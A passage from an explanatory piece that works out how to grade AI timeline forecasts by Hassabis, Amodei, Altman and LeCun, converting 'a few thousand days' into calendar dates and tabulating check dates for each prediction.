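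The forecast is still open, with more than four years left, and the evidence so far doesn't help much in judging it. Hassabis said that proving existing hypotheses isn't enough, so even a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which would be one of the greatest results in mathematics, wouldn't qualify. The enzyme system would be closer to what he meant if Claude had suggested it without the Copenhagen findings, but whether it did is disputed.

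If AI meets the criterion before 2028, Hassabis was too cautious, although a judge who reads "3-5 years" only as a deadline would call him right. If AI hasn't met it by the end of 2030, the forecast has failed. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Dario Amodei expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. If nothing of the kind has happened by January 2028, Amodei will have been wrong, but Hassabis's forecast will still have almost three years left.

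### Altman's "a few thousand days"

Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* appeared on 23 September 2024 (Altman, 2024). Counted from that date, the range of 2,000 to 5,000 days runs from 16 March 2030 to 2 June 2038, and 3,000 days end on 10 December 2032.

If people read "a few" in "a few thousand days" as they do in "a few dents", the median reading is about 3,300 days, or October 2033. The middle 80% of readings run from May 2029 to September 2041. That range is more than twelve years wide because "a few" counts thousands of days, and each thousand is nearly three years, so Altman's use of days doesn't make the forecast any more exact.

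In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal presented LeCun and Altman as disagreeing about AGI. Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic* quotes the article as saying that LeCun thought talk of AGI within a few thousand days was likely premature. But ten years is 3,652 days, which most people would accept as a few thousand. If LeCun meant about ten years, his forecast was nearly the same as Altman's.

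However, they weren't talking about quite the same event. The article describes Altman as predicting AGI, but the sentence Morris quotes from Altman's essay is about superintelligence. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, so Altman was more optimistic than the matching dates suggest.

By 2026 their forecasts had diverged. At a summit in India, Altman suggested that early versions of superintelligence could arrive within a few years. LeCun, asked about this soon afterwards, answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports both remarks. By the convention for "a few years", the last check on Altman's newer forecast falls in early 2032, six years before the longest fair reading of the old one ends.

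| Check date | Forecast | If the event has happened | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2030 | Altman, 2,000 days to superintelligence | It came sooner than "a few thousand days" | Still open |
| October 2034 | LeCun, ten years to human-level AI | Wrong if he meant "at least", about right or early if he meant "around" | Right if he meant "at least", late if he meant "around" |
| 2 June 2038 | Altman, 5,000 days to superintelligence | Right | Wrong on any ordinary reading of "a few" |

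Altman could dispute the last entry because his hedged wording sets no latest date. A fair judge could accept that and leave the forecast ungraded, but should then give him no credit if superintelligence arrives in 2033.

LeCun and Altman mainly disagree about method, so even a clear result on these dates wouldn't settle their dispute. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. Altman's date could still prove right if LeCun is right about the method, for example if a world model reached human level in 2033 and superintelligence soon followed.
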